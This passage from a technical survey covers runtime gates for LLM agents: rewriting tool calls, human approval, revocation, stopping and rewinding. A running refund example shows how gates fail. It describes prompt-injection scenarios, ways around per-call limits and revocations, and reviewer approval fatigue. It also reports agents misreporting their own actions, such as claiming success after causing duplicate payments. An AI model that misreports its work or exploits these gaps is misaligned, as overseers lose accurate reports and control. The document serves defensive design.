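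The function matches only three digits, two digits and four digits separated by hyphens, so a social security number without hyphens passes unchanged. It also removes any order number with the same hyphenated format. The developer also has to decide what happens if the handler fails. By default, an error ends the agent's run, but if the handler is set to proceed on error, the original email goes out with the numbers still in it.

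### The agent doesn't know about the clamp

Suppose Rule A is the gate's only rule. The agent requests a refund of $900, the gate changes the amount to $200, and the payment tool returns only "success". The conversation now contains a request for $900 followed by a success message, with no record of the change, so the agent will probably tell the customer that $900 is on its way.

The gate has enforced the payment limit correctly but has left the agent with a false account of what happened, and this mistake can spread to later steps. The agent might close the ticket, record a full refund in the customer's file or turn down a complaint about the missing $700.

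Strands Agents' documentation says the model gets a reason or feedback when a handler denies a call or asks for another attempt, but it describes no such notice for Transform. Transform also works after a tool call, so the developer could add a notice with a second handler that changes "success" to "The request was for $900. The gate paid $200. The other $700 needs approval." Ligatti and Reddy's model allows for this kind of change to a result. The agent could still misreport the amount, so it is safer to have code send the customer a confirmation with the figure from the payment record.

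A gate can change an action without telling the agent when nothing depends on the result. *Soteria* (2026) describes a gate that treats two kinds of invalid call differently. If the agent tries to skip a required check partway through its task, the gate blocks the call and returns an error that lists the available actions. The gate silently drops a stray call made after the task has reached its final state, because the agent has no further step to get wrong.

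A gate can also suggest a rewrite instead of applying it. *MENTOR* (2026) describes a gate that blocks an unsafe call and returns either repaired arguments or the name of a call that has to come first. This is block-and-revise with a ready-made correction. The model makes the new call itself, so the conversation matches what runs. A second version of MENTOR also blocks tokens that would form an unsafe call while the model is writing it, which requires control over how the model generates text.

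*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) also has the model produce a new call under constraints. It proves that if the calls so far obey the specification, any call its procedure returns will keep the sequence compliant. This soundness result doesn't guarantee that the new call serves the customer's request. After a fixed number of failed attempts, the procedure returns an error call instead.

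### Five refunds under the limit

Reporting the change to the agent can bring back the problem of split refunds. Once the agent learns that $700 is still outstanding, the obvious next step is to request it, and the gate clamps each new request until five payments have added up to $900. This can happen even if the agent is only trying to finish the refund it started, not to evade the rule.

The clamp is still sound for the rule as the developer wrote it, which limits each call. A running total for the order closes the gap here too. If the limit is L and the gate has already paid T on the order, it should change a proposed amount p to

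min(p, L − T).

With a total limit of $200 and five proposals of $180 each, the gate pays the first in full, cuts the second to $20, and rejects the other three. The gate's code needs access to the running total, which is usually easy to provide because checks like those of Reddy and colleagues already read the database.

A gate that keeps totals needs memory. A refund rule, for example, must store one number for each order. In theory, a sum over a program's whole history can grow without limit, but Schneider expected practical policies to need only modest storage. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), which applies the theory of runtime enforcement to tool-using agents, also works with a finite-memory gate.

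If the agent proposes two refunds at the same time and the gate reads the total before either has gone through, both calls appear to have the full $200 available. The gate can prevent this by adding each amount to the total before it runs the call, and subtracting it again if the payment fails.

The developer also has to choose what the total covers. An agent can stay under a per-order limit by spreading payments over several orders, or by issuing store credit instead of a refund. Schneider warns of the same difficulty with his rule against sending messages, which has to cover every way a program can send one, and some of those may be well hidden.

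### When a rewrite is safe

If a thief is behind the refund request, as Rules B and C suggest, the clamp still pays out $200, while a refusal would pay nothing. The thief can also repeat the request on other orders and collect up to $200 each time, even if the gate tracks the total for each order perfectly.

The clamp fails because it changes the amount, while the suspicion is about the recipient. Clamping can also fail when only Rule A fires. If the agent proposed $900 because it misread $9.00, the nearest permitted value, $200, is unrelated to the correct amount, and paying it would overpay the customer by $191.

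These cases suggest a test for whether a rewrite is safe. The developer lists the plausible reasons why a call set off the trigger, then checks that the rewrite is no worse than doing nothing under each of them.

| Why the agent proposed $900 | If the gate pays nothing | If the gate pays $200 |
|---|---|---|
| The customer is owed $900 | The customer waits for $900 | The customer waits for $700 |
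| The agent misread $9.00 | The customer waits for $9 | The company overpays by $191 |
| A thief made the request | The company loses nothing | The company loses $200 |

The clamp is better than doing nothing only in the first case, so it doesn't pass. A shorter list of search results passes in most settings, because a search that returns too little rarely does more harm than one that never runs.

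A company might accept a small risk for faster service. Let q be the probability that the customer is owed nothing, and let b be the value of paying an honest customer $200 now instead of after a review. If the company can't recover money it has paid out wrongly, the clamp is worthwhile only if (1 − q)·b > q·$200. If b is $10, q has to be below about 4.8%. That may hold for ordinary refunds over the limit, but it's much harder to justify after someone has changed the destination account.

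A rewritten call has to pass every rule, not only the one that prompted the change, because an edit that satisfies one rule can break another. In Strands Agents, handlers that ran before a Transform don't automatically check the changed call. The agent also has to be told what ran, unless no later step depends on it.

One rewrite of the refund comes close to meeting all these conditions. The gate can replace the refund call with one that creates a request for $900 in a review queue, and return a message to the agent that no money has moved. An honest customer waits no longer than they would after a refusal, a misread amount can still be corrected, and a thief gets a pending request instead of money.

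## Pausing for a person's decision

Rule B pauses the refund because someone changed the bank account that morning, and neither the gate's code nor the model can determine whether it was the customer or a thief. A staff member can find out by phoning the customer on an older number. This takes time, so the run has to be able to resume after the wait, and the facts behind the decision may change before the refund is sent.

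### How a pause works

For the $900 refund, a pause has six steps:

1. The gate saves the state of the run, including the conversation, the proposed call and a record of the steps already finished.
2. It creates an approval request for this exact call, with the order number, the amount and the destination account.
3. It notifies someone who has the authority to approve the refund.
4. It waits. The process can shut down in the meantime, because the state is in storage.
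5. When the answer arrives, the gate checks that the facts behind the approval still hold.
6. It runs the refund once, or cancels it and tells the agent why.

*Tool Selection Is Not Execution* (Das, 2026), a draft proposal for an internet standard, describes a way to tie an approval to one call. The gate puts the arguments into a standard format and computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any argument changes. The approval contains this hash and an expiry time. Just before the tool runs, the gate hashes the actual arguments and blocks the call if the hashes differ. An approval for a refund of 12.00 therefore can't authorise one of 1,200.00. Das contrasts this with a general permission to "use tools" for a session, which an agent can obtain for a search and then use for a transfer.

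The reviewer also needs to see the arguments of the tool call that the gate will run. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) takes them from a trusted record of tool calls instead of the agent's description. An agent that has followed planted instructions might describe a payment as routine.

### What can change before the refund runs

Matching hashes show only that the call has not changed. While the refund waits, another agent may pay part of it, or the customer may receive a replacement. If the call refers to "the account on file" instead of giving the account number, someone can change that number without changing the hash.

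LLM agents often read something in one step and act on it in a later one, and what they read can change in between. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use gap, and *Mind the Gap* (2025) applies the idea to LLM agents. Pausing for a person's decision can stretch the gap from seconds to days.

*Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes* (2026) demonstrates the problem with live models. One session read a protected file and queued a change for approval. While it waited, a second session got approval for its own change and saved a newer version of the file. When the first session's approval arrived, the software rechecked the requester, file path, operation type and permissions, but not the file's version, so it overwrote the newer content. Only one execution reached that point, so the experiment shows that the failure can happen, but not how often.

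Another change can still arrive after the versions are compared and before the write. The check and the write therefore have to be a single atomic operation, with nothing else happening between them. For the refund, the payment service would check the balance and the account in the same database transaction that records the payment.

The simplest version check cancels the refund if anything in the customer's record has changed, even a corrected phone number. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and Yao, 2026) compares this with checking only the facts that affect whether the action is safe. In its example, an agent plans to promote a data snapshot that has passed validation. An audit update and a failed validation both change the snapshot's version number, but only the failed validation makes the promotion unsafe. For the refund, the system would check that the order still has $900 left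 to refund and that the destination is still the approved account. This cancels fewer valid approvals, but the developer has to think of every relevant fact. If the developer might have missed one, the version check is safer because its mistakes lead to another approval request instead of a wrong payment.

Approvals can also go out of date, and checking each condition separately can miss this. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) describes a case where someone grants approval 3 for version 7 of a ticket and approval 4 for version 8, and approval 4 is then revoked. If the gate checks separately for a live approval and for an approval of version 8, both checks pass, although no live approval covers version 8. The gate has to find one approval that meets every condition. It should also confirm that the agent still has the refund tool, in case a rule revoked it during the wait.

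### One approval, several payments

An approval for one refund should also work only once. In Das's design, the gate marks the approval as used in the same atomic step that runs the call.

*Resume Means Resume* (Khan, 2026) calls this property "consume-once" and tests how five agent frameworks save and resume their runs. LangGraph handled repeated answers correctly when they arrived one after another. But when several processes resumed the same approval at once, each could run the approved action. In 36 of 40 test configurations, the action ran as many times as there were processes. A double click that reaches two servers could therefore pay the $900 twice. Khan fixed this by making each process claim the approval in shared storage before running anything. With this fix, the action ran only once in each of ten repeated tests.

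A single process can also repeat work. According to LangChain's documentation, a paused LangGraph run resumes from the beginning of the node (one unit of the developer's code) where it paused, so anything in that node before the pause runs again. If the node emails the customer that the refund is under review and then pauses, the customer gets the email twice. The developer can avoid this by putting the email in an earlier node.

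Crashes cause similar repeats. Khan killed a LangGraph process after it had saved the result of a finished task, and the task ran again on recovery. CrewAI also reran completed work when it resumed, contrary to its documentation. The saved state still looked correct, and the duplicate appeared only in a separate log of outside effects. These tests used no language models and covered versions available in July 2026, so later releases may behave differently.

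The gate can also lose the payment service's reply. If the refund request times out, the money may have moved, or the request may still be in transit. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) studied this problem with simulated services, nine models and 25,930 test episodes. When the first request had gone through and only the reply was lost, the strongest models checked the records before retrying and caused a duplicate in 0.5% of episodes. When the first request was still in transit, it did not yet appear in the records, and retrying caused a duplicate in 56% of episodes.

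Li proves that checking the records can't solve the second case without a known limit on how long a request may stay in transit. An idempotency key, which is an identifier sent with a request, can solve it because the service performs each key's action at most once and returns the original result for any repeat. Letting agents attach a key to every write reduced duplicates from 28% to 4%. The remaining duplicates came from agents that left the key off the first attempt or changed it on the retry.

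For an approved refund, the gate's code can prevent both mistakes by creating the key along with the approval request and storing the key in the saved state. Every process that resumes the run then sends the same key. The agent's report is a poor way to find duplicates, since agents reported success in 90% of the episodes where they had caused a duplicate.

### What people are asked to approve

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) surveys 59 papers, 21 production agent systems and 26 security plugins as of April 2026. Approval at runtime appears in 15 of the 21 systems, but in only five papers and four plugins. The product counts come from public documentation, and one researcher classified most of the material while a second spot-checked the work.

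The survey describes several choices behind an approval request.

| Choice | Range in the survey | For the refund |
|---|---|---|
| What the person approves | One call, a batch of calls, a plan, a file change or a wider permission | One refund call |
| Granularity | Per command, tool, plan or session, or adjusted to the risk | Per refund |
| Trigger | Every action, leaving an isolated environment, high estimated risk, a dangerous pattern, a user's rule or low confidence | A recently changed account |
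| Options | Approve or reject, with some products adding a remembered choice, editing or feedback | Approve, edit or reject |

Approving a whole plan means fewer interruptions, but the plan may lack the details that matter. Someone who approves "check the order, then refund the customer" hasn't seen which bank account will receive the refund. Session-wide permission has the same problem, since the user grants it before the agent has proposed a particular call.

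Many products let the user choose "always allow", which permanently increases what the agent can do without review. For refunds, that choice would switch off Rule B for later changes of account, when the check is needed most. Editing a call is less risky if the gate treats the edited version as a new call. A reviewer who lowers $900 to $200 has changed the arguments, so the gate must compute a new hash and rerun its other rules.

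### When nobody answers

Reviewers sometimes don't respond because they have gone home, missed the notification or ignored the request. An approval gate can then reject the action, approve it or keep waiting, and current products include examples of all three.

Cursor, a coding tool, treats silence as a refusal when its agent asks to switch modes. According to a reply in *Cursor*'s forum thread *Don't skip plan mode if I don't respond fast enough*, these requests expire after 15 seconds. If the user is in another window, Cursor tells the agent that the user rejected the switch, though the user never clicked "Reject". This fails closed, but it gives the agent a false reason, and the agent may abandon a plan the user would have accepted. A separate "expired" result would let the agent ask again later.

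Jules, Google's coding agent, eventually approves its own plan if the user navigates away, according to Google's *Reviewing plans & giving feedback*. Automatic approval is easier to defend for Jules than for a refund, because Jules works on a copy of the code in a virtual machine. If a refund were approved this way, a thief would only have to wait for the timer, and could send the request at night, when a person is less likely to respond in time.

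LangGraph waits indefinitely for a person's decision, so it never treats a lack of response as a decision. However, an honest customer may wait forever, and an approval given three weeks later may rest on facts that are no longer true. The longer the wait, the more important the re-check before execution becomes.

Das specifies that a timeout must refuse the action or escalate it, and never place a charge. For the refund, the gate could pass the request to a second reviewer after a few hours and cancel it after a day, with a message to the customer explaining the delay. The gate also has to handle an approval that arrives just as the request expires. If the request can leave the "pending" state only once, whichever change reaches storage first takes effect and the gate ignores the other.

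### How well people review

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the figure at 93%. A high rate doesn't prove carelessness, since most commands are probably harmless and the same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents.

Many users also avoid the prompts. Anthropic found that 62% had either turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 of the reports, users had set the agent to run without asking. In 31, the prompt didn't give them enough information to judge the action. Approving `python3 setup.py`, for example, lets any code in the script run.

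Anthropic also tested human reviewers through a research vendor, which gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command, while the auto mode classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. That decline fits approval fatigue, in which people stop reading requests after seeing too many, although testers who reached 50 prompts may have differed from the rest. Anthropic was testing its own product. The testers also had no projects of their own to protect, so people may be more careful in real work.

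*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) looked for the same effect in real reviews of code written by agents. Among people who reviewed repeatedly, approval rates rose by about nine percentage points over time, with similar increases for three agents. Better code could also explain the rise, and the researchers describe their attempt to separate the two explanations as underpowered.

The information shown in an approval prompt also affects people's decisions. In a study by Hossain and colleagues, 80 volunteers made 960 approval decisions, half of them on unsafe requests. Each volunteer used one of four interfaces. In one scenario, a user allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Instructions hidden in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file and ask to send it to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name all look acceptable, and only the history shows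 the problem.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The user's instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from showing more information. The benefit of stating the consequence is less certain. After adjustment, stating it reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 points compared with the log, but the 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. The researchers did not preregister their analysis. The study also supplied correct statements of the consequence, whereas the software that produces them detected 89.2% of 120 violations in a separate test, and a reviewer would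 get no warning about the rest.

Even with the short description, these volunteers refused 45% of unsafe requests, far more than Anthropic's testers did. The tasks were very different, but one likely reason is that the volunteers were only reviewing requests, and half of them were unsafe. Anthropic's testers were doing other work and saw one dangerous command among many ordinary ones, which is closer to how most people see these prompts.

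### Escalation after repeated denials

Claude Code's auto mode reverses the usual order of review by having a classifier judge actions first and involving a person when Claude can't make progress. After the classifier denies three actions in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to asking the user for approval. Without a user interface, the process ends instead.

The two limits catch different patterns. Three denials in a row suggest that the agent is stuck on one action, or that the classifier keeps wrongly blocking it. An agent that mixes blocked calls with harmless ones may never get three in a row, but it will eventually reach 20 in total. Anthropic describes the limits as protection against an agent that keeps pushing towards something the user wouldn't want. Until a limit is reached, a mistaken block usually leads to one retry and doesn't interrupt anyone.

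Counting denials works less well for the refund. A thief needs only one payment, so if the check misses the first attempt, the count never starts. Rule B therefore has to pause the first suspicious call. A limit on repeated denials could still help with the agent's other actions, provided the person who takes over can see the earlier attempts. Otherwise that person might mistake the fourth request for the first and approve something the gate has already blocked three times.

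### Many agents and few reviewers

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a gate that sends a reviewer five actions a day with one that sends 500. Each request uses up some of the reviewer's attention, and a tired reviewer starts to approve without reading, so the second gate can be less safe than it appears. The paper supports this with a model of reviewers rather than a study of real ones, though the fall from 17% to 5% among Anthropic's testers is consistent with this claim.

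Attentive review takes a lot of time. If a thousand agents each escalate five actions a day, people have to review 5,000 requests. The median time per request was 33 seconds for the best interface in the study by Hossain and colleagues. At that rate, reviewers would spend about 46 hours a day reading, which would take six people working eight-hour shifts without a break. Phoning customers would take far longer.

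Wang and colleagues reply that poor review is a reason to improve the design rather than remove people. They point to browser security warnings, which worked better after researchers simplified the wording, showed fewer warnings and made the safe choice the default. They also argue that a more capable model would still need people, because it can't know a preference the user never stated. Products have moved towards automation since their survey. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode, in which a classifier makes most of the decisions users used to make, the default for most individual and team plans.

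Developers can require a person's approval only for actions that are hard to reverse. Anthropic recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. Wang and colleagues describe a research system, RTBAS, that requires approval only when the estimated risk is high. In controlled tests, it stopped every targeted attack and reduced the agent's usefulness by 2%. None of the products Wang and colleagues surveyed had adopted this approach.

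Irreversibility alone is too broad a test for when a support agent should pause, because the agent may send thousands of emails a day and can't recall any of them. The developer also has to consider how much harm a mistake could do. The agent would then pause before making a large payment to a new account but not before sending a delivery update.

Reducing the number of requests won't by itself make reviewers reliable. Anthropic's testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in their sessions. For the few refunds that Rule B pauses, the gate can show the reviewer when the account changed. It can also require the reviewer to record that the customer confirmed the new account by phone, using a number on file before the change. This prevents the reviewer from approving the payment with a single click, though they can still falsify the record.

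## Revoking tools, stopping the run and undoing changes

Refusing the $900 refund doesn't remove the planted instructions that Rule C checks for, so the rule revokes the refund tool too. A gate can also end the run or reverse steps the agent has already taken. These responses affect much more than the rejected call, so a mistaken check does more damage.

### Three places to take a tool away

According to *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025), an agent typically has the same access to every tool, even when its current task doesn't require it. A developer can revoke the refund tool in three places.

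| Place | What changes | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| The tool list sent to the model | The model no longer sees a description of the tool | The model can still write a call to it, since earlier calls in the conversation show its name |
| The gate | Every refund call that reaches the gate fails | Calls that bypass the gate, and refunds already on their way |
| The credential | The payment service rejects the agent's access token | Tokens derived from that one, cached permissions and work the service has already accepted |

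Hiding a tool is the easiest of these. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an audit of three agent frameworks. All three control which tools a model sees, but by default none checks the argument values of each call. A model can still name a tool that isn't on its list. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) excluded 117 of 1,000 runs with Llama 3.3 70B from one analysis because the model had invented tool names. If the agent's software runs any function whose name it recognises, the hidden refund tool still works. So the gate must also refuse the call, and hiding the tool mainly keeps the model from wasting attempts on it.

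Invalidating the credential also stops calls that never reach the gate, such as those from a script the agent has written to contact the payment service directly. But if twenty agents share one token, revoking it cuts off all twenty. *Optional Traps* (2026) describes a test in which each agent had its own signed identity. A gateway offered a group of attacking agents a fake credential as bait and revoked any agent that used it. Three agents used it within a minute of receiving it. The gateway denied their next 58 requests, while the other agents kept their access.

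### What a revocation leaves running

A refund request that reached the payment service one second before the revocation may still go through. Khan tested a similar case in six agent frameworks by cancelling a run while a tool was busy. In all five Python frameworks, a tool running on a separate worker thread completed its action after the caller was notified of the cancellation. Tools written as asynchronous functions stopped in the three Python frameworks where Khan tested them. Whether a cancellation works can therefore depend on how the tool was written, which the person cancelling is unlikely to know.

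*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) lists other things that can outlast a revoked token, including queued messages, scheduled jobs, reservations and credentials the agent has passed to sub-agents. Rerunning old work can also bypass a revocation. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* cites a 2024 security advisory about a plugin for Jenkins, a tool that automates software builds. The plugin let users rebuild an earlier run after someone had revoked the approval for its script.

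Researchers in capability security worked on the problem of copies long before LLM agents existed. A capability is an unforgeable reference to an object that also grants the right to use it. Programs can pass capabilities to each other, so the owner can't track down every copy. In his 1974 doctoral thesis, David Redell described a scheme in which the owner hands out a reference to an intermediary that forwards requests to the object. The owner can later switch off the intermediary, which disables every copy at once.

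An action gate can serve as this intermediary, as long as the agent never holds the payment service's credential. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) tests a design in which the agent's code names a connector, and a separate vault supplies the credential and completes the call. A sub-agent can copy the connector's name but can't use it once the gate stops accepting it.

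The gate also has to look up the permission at every use. *The Detour Is the Danger* (2026) compares a static check with a live check, which consults the current permissions before each sensitive operation. Across 112 scripted operations whose authority had expired, changed or otherwise lapsed, the static check rejected none and the live check rejected all. With the live check, legitimate recovery after a change still succeeded in all 16 cases where the authority remained valid. These were local tests with no model planning the payments.

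Even a live check at the gate can't recall work that another service has accepted. Zhu and Wang add a check at that service, called a fence, that runs when the action is about to take effect. In their tests, an action scheduled before the revocation still went through in two runs that only cancelled the task and in one that only withdrew the authority behind it. In two runs with a fence, the fence rejected the action. Their protocol also reports whether the revocation is complete, incomplete or unknown, and never counts a timeout as complete. The support team needs to make the same distinction before telling a customer that no money has left.

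Shared sub-agents make this harder. Suppose one payment worker serves both the suspicious ticket and an unrelated one. Shutting the worker down would also stop the unrelated refund, but leaving it running would let the suspicious one continue. Zhu and Wang's system records which grant of authority each piece of work relies on. The worker can then continue with the unrelated ticket, and it can take over work from the suspicious ticket only if the unrelated ticket's authority is enough to cover that work on its own.

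### How much to revoke

The developer has to decide what a revocation covers, how long it lasts and who can end it.

| Choice | Narrow | Broad | For Rule C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | The refund tool | Every tool that can move money | Refunds, store credit and writes to the payments database |
| Runs | This run | Every run of the agent | This run and any other that has read the attachment |
| Duration | One call, or a few minutes | Until further notice | Until someone has checked the attachment |
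| Restoring access | Code, when a condition holds | A person | A person |

If the developer revokes only the refund tool, the agent can still issue store credit or email a colleague in finance to ask for the payment. The developer can label each tool by its effects and revoke every tool labeled "moves money". Email is harder to revoke because the agent needs it to answer customers, but the gate could restrict it to the customer's own address.

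These labels go out of date. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that an agent's powers grow without any new code when someone adds a tool or a tool server changes its descriptions. It recommends reviewing permissions each time. Without that review, the revocation would not cover a new "goodwill payment" tool.

Several recent systems routinely narrow an agent's access instead of waiting for a rejected call. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) describes AgenTRIM, which restricts the available tools at each step, and Conseca, which generates a policy for each task. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes Progent, in which a language model drafts and updates rules about tools and arguments, and ordinary code checks each call against them. A logic solver examines the updates, and any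 that would expand the agent's privileges need approval.

It also makes sense for access under Rule C to be easier to lose than to regain, because mistakenly restoring access could pay a thief, which is worse than delaying a refund by mistakenly revoking it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly recommends that an agent's access adjust as its task changes, but that any increase require explicit authorisation.

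*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) proposes that an agent start with little authority, acquire more within limits set by its owner, and release what it no longer needs. Revoking a permission in such a system has to include lowering those limits, or the agent could ask for the refund tool again and get it.

*LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (2025) recommends a stricter approach, in which extra rights are granted for one action and removed as soon as it finishes. The support agent would then have no standing permission to issue refunds, so Rule C would have little to revoke and would only need to prevent the next grant.

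### When the alarm is false

The main objection to revocation is that one false alarm can make the agent fail its whole task. Block-and-revise lets the agent try again, but an agent whose payment tool has been revoked can't pay even if its next proposal is correct.

Bait credentials, like classifiers, can cause false alarms. The test in *Optional Traps* included a legitimate agent with the correct key in its prompt. It fetched a debugging page anyway, used the "leaked" credential it found there instead of its own key, and lost its access. The trigger worked as designed, since the agent had used the bait, but the assumption that only an attacker would use it was wrong.

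One reply is to make the revocation temporary. Zhu and Wang mention leases, which are rights that expire after a fixed term unless renewed. A temporary revocation instead restores access automatically, so a false alarm causes a delay rather than a permanent loss. This works well when the reason for suspicion fades with time, as with a sudden burst of calls.

A time limit on the revocation works badly for Rule C, because the attachment will still be in the conversation when access returns. The revocation should end when something relevant has changed, such as a person clearing the attachment or a new run starting without it. The time limit can apply to the person's review instead, as it does when Rule B pauses a refund.

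Narrowing the scope of a revocation often reduces the damage more than shortening it. Suppose the company's agents handle 30 refunds an hour. Revoking the refund tool everywhere for an hour delays about 30 customers, while revoking it for one ticket delays one. The agent on that ticket can still look up the order and explain the delay. The loss a company should accept depends on how often the check is wrong.

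### When stopping is unsafe

Ending the run takes away every tool at once. It also leaves the agent's work at whatever point it had reached, so it may be less safe than it seems.

Suppose an agent is moving a shop's 10,000 customer records to a new database table. It copies them in batches, deletes each batch from the old table, and will switch the shop's software to the new table at the end. If the gate ends the run after 6,000 records, the software can find only the 4,000 customers left in the old table. Switching early would hide those 4,000 instead. Someone has to finish the migration or move the 6,000 records back, and both require the write access that the stop removed.

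The developer can avoid this by copying all the records and switching the software before deleting anything, so that the shop works wherever the run stops. If the order can't change, the developer can write code in advance that moves each finished batch back. The gate would run that code after a stop, without asking the model.

A stop can also separate two actions that belong together. Khan ran 1,000 randomly generated workflows in LangGraph, each with one approval pause. All 577 actions scheduled in the same step as a pause went ahead while the run was waiting. If the model requests the refund and a confirmation email in the same step, the customer could receive the confirmation while the refund is on hold. Khan's remedy is an external gate that every action must pass, which holds the email until the refund is approved or rejected.

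Stopping a robot can cause physical problems, because the stopped machine may be blocking a corridor or pressing against something. *AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) describes a gate for robots whose plans come from an LLM. An operator signs a mission that lists the permitted actions, objects, regions and limits, and ordinary code checks each proposed action against it. The permissions can shrink during the mission, so an action allowed before a pickup can be forbidden after delivery. In 240 trials with planted instructions, two models proposed 109 unauthorised actions, and the gate rejected all of them.

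AuthGuard-R fails closed for ordinary mission actions. An expired mission, a missing field or a crash in the checker all lead to a refusal. But refusing everything could leave the robot in a dangerous position, so the design allows a small set of emergency actions that the operator authorises in advance:

- stop moving
- release dangerous force
- return to a marked safe position
- ask a person for help.

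A separate policy covers these actions and sets narrow conditions on the robot's state. Chepuri and Srivastava report no test of the emergency set, but another of their results shows why the conditions matter. The robot was supposed to return to base only when its battery was low, but an early version of the mission left this condition out, so the gate accepted a return to base that it should have rejected. After they added the condition, the gate rejected the same action.

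An attacker may also want the robot to stop. Chepuri and Srivastava describe attacks that use repeated false warnings to keep a robot idle without making it do anything unsafe. Text on a sign in the camera's view therefore shouldn't be enough to trigger an emergency action.

The support agent could have a similar set. If the agent has locked an order while working on it, a sudden stop would leave the order locked and delay the delivery. The gate's code could still unlock the order, pass the ticket to a person and send the customer a fixed message. None of these actions moves money, so they can safely stay available even when the gate has revoked everything else.

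### Reversible effects, compensation and corrections

Undoing an action is a useful fallback when a check flags it only after the agent has acted. The gate's options depend on the action's effect. Khan uses the term "commit point" for the moment after which a tool can't undo its action by itself, such as when a mail server accepts an email for delivery.

| Effect | Example | What the gate can do |
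|---|---|---|
| Reversible | A changed file with a saved copy | Restore the earlier version |
| Needs compensation | A paid refund | Reclaim the money in a new transaction |
| Irreversible | A sent email | Send a correction |

A compensating action makes up for an earlier one without erasing it. Reclaiming the refund leaves two transactions in the records. It works only if the money is still in the account, and a thief will probably have emptied it. For a task with several steps, the developer writes a compensating action for each step, and the gate runs them in reverse order. If the agent closed an order and then refunded it, the gate reclaims the money before reopening the order.

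Revocation can interfere with compensation. If the gate invalidates the agent's payment credential, the gate may also lose the ability to reclaim the refund. The code that reclaims payments should have its own credential, which the model can't use.

Whether an action can be undone also depends on preparation. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that routine engineering work often destroys information. Dropping a database column, for example, deletes its values. A backup made beforehand makes the change reversible. Similarly, holding outgoing emails for five minutes allows them to be cancelled in that time, but it delays replies.

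### How AgentRewind returns to an earlier state

Zhuang and colleagues built a system that lets an agent go back to an earlier point in its run and try something else. Before each decision t by the model, the system saves a checkpoint

d_t = (c_t, s_t),

where c_t is the conversation and s_t is the state of the files in the agent's workspace. When the agent decides that it is stuck, it chooses a checkpoint and writes a note about what it has learned. The system restores the files and the conversation together, adds the note, and lets the agent continue. It takes the earlier tool results from its log instead of running those tools again.

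The researchers tested this on 82 long engineering tasks. Each time the agent submitted its work, a program checked the result against a hidden list of requirements and described the first one that failed. The run ended in failure if five submissions in a row failed the same requirement. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed, averaged over three runs.

| What happened after a rejected submission | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 mini |
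|---|---|---|
| The agent continued from where it was | 62.2 | 33.7 |
| The agent started again with notes on its failures | 78.0 | 43.1 |
| The agent continued, and a monitor reviewed every action | 34.1 | 36.2 |
| The agent could rewind | 87.8 | 51.2 |

Rewinding did best with both models, though with GPT-5.4 mini its lead over starting again could be chance. Starting again throws away good work along with the mistakes. On a second benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.0, it scored 70.8%, compared with 78.7% for continuing and 83.1% for rewinding. The researchers also gave 50 failed runs a fresh chance from the same state. Agents that could rewind rescued 30% of them, compared with 8% for agents that could only continue.

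These results concern rejected work rather than rejected actions. Only the strategy with a monitor resembles an action gate, because a small language model could block each tool call before it ran. With GPT-5.4, the monitor nearly halved the success rate. The benchmark measures only completed tasks, so it captures this drop but not any harm the monitor prevented. The researchers also did not combine the monitor with rewinding, which would have tested undo as a fallback for a gate.

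Restoring only half of the state can be worse than restoring nothing. GPT-5.4 succeeded 43.9% of the time when the system rewound the conversation but left the files as they were, compared with 62.2% when it continued without restoring anything. The rewound conversation no longer matched the files on disk, much as the support agent still treated the refund as $900 after the silent clamp. Without the note about the failed attempt, success was 51.2%, probably because agents repeated their mistakes.

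### Rewinding after a payment

AgentRewind restores files in the workspace but can't undo network requests or calls to outside services. If the support agent rewinds past a refund it has paid, the payment is no longer in the conversation, and the agent could pay the refund again. A warning in the note might prevent this, but the model writes the note and may leave the payment out.

The gate should therefore keep its records where a rewind cannot reset them. These include the running total for each order, used approvals and current revocations. Chepuri and Srivastava identify the same risk in AuthGuard-R, where restoring an old copy of the mission registry could make a used mission valid again.

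Rewinding could still help with Rule C because it can remove the planted instructions from the conversation, which block-and-revise can't do. The gate would have to choose a checkpoint from before the agent opened the attachment, and its code would have to write the note, since a manipulated model might copy the instructions into it. AgentRewind has the model do both, so a developer would need to change the design. The agent may also open the attachment again after the rewind, so the refund tool has to stay revoked until someone has checked the attachment.

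## How robots settle conflicts between behaviours

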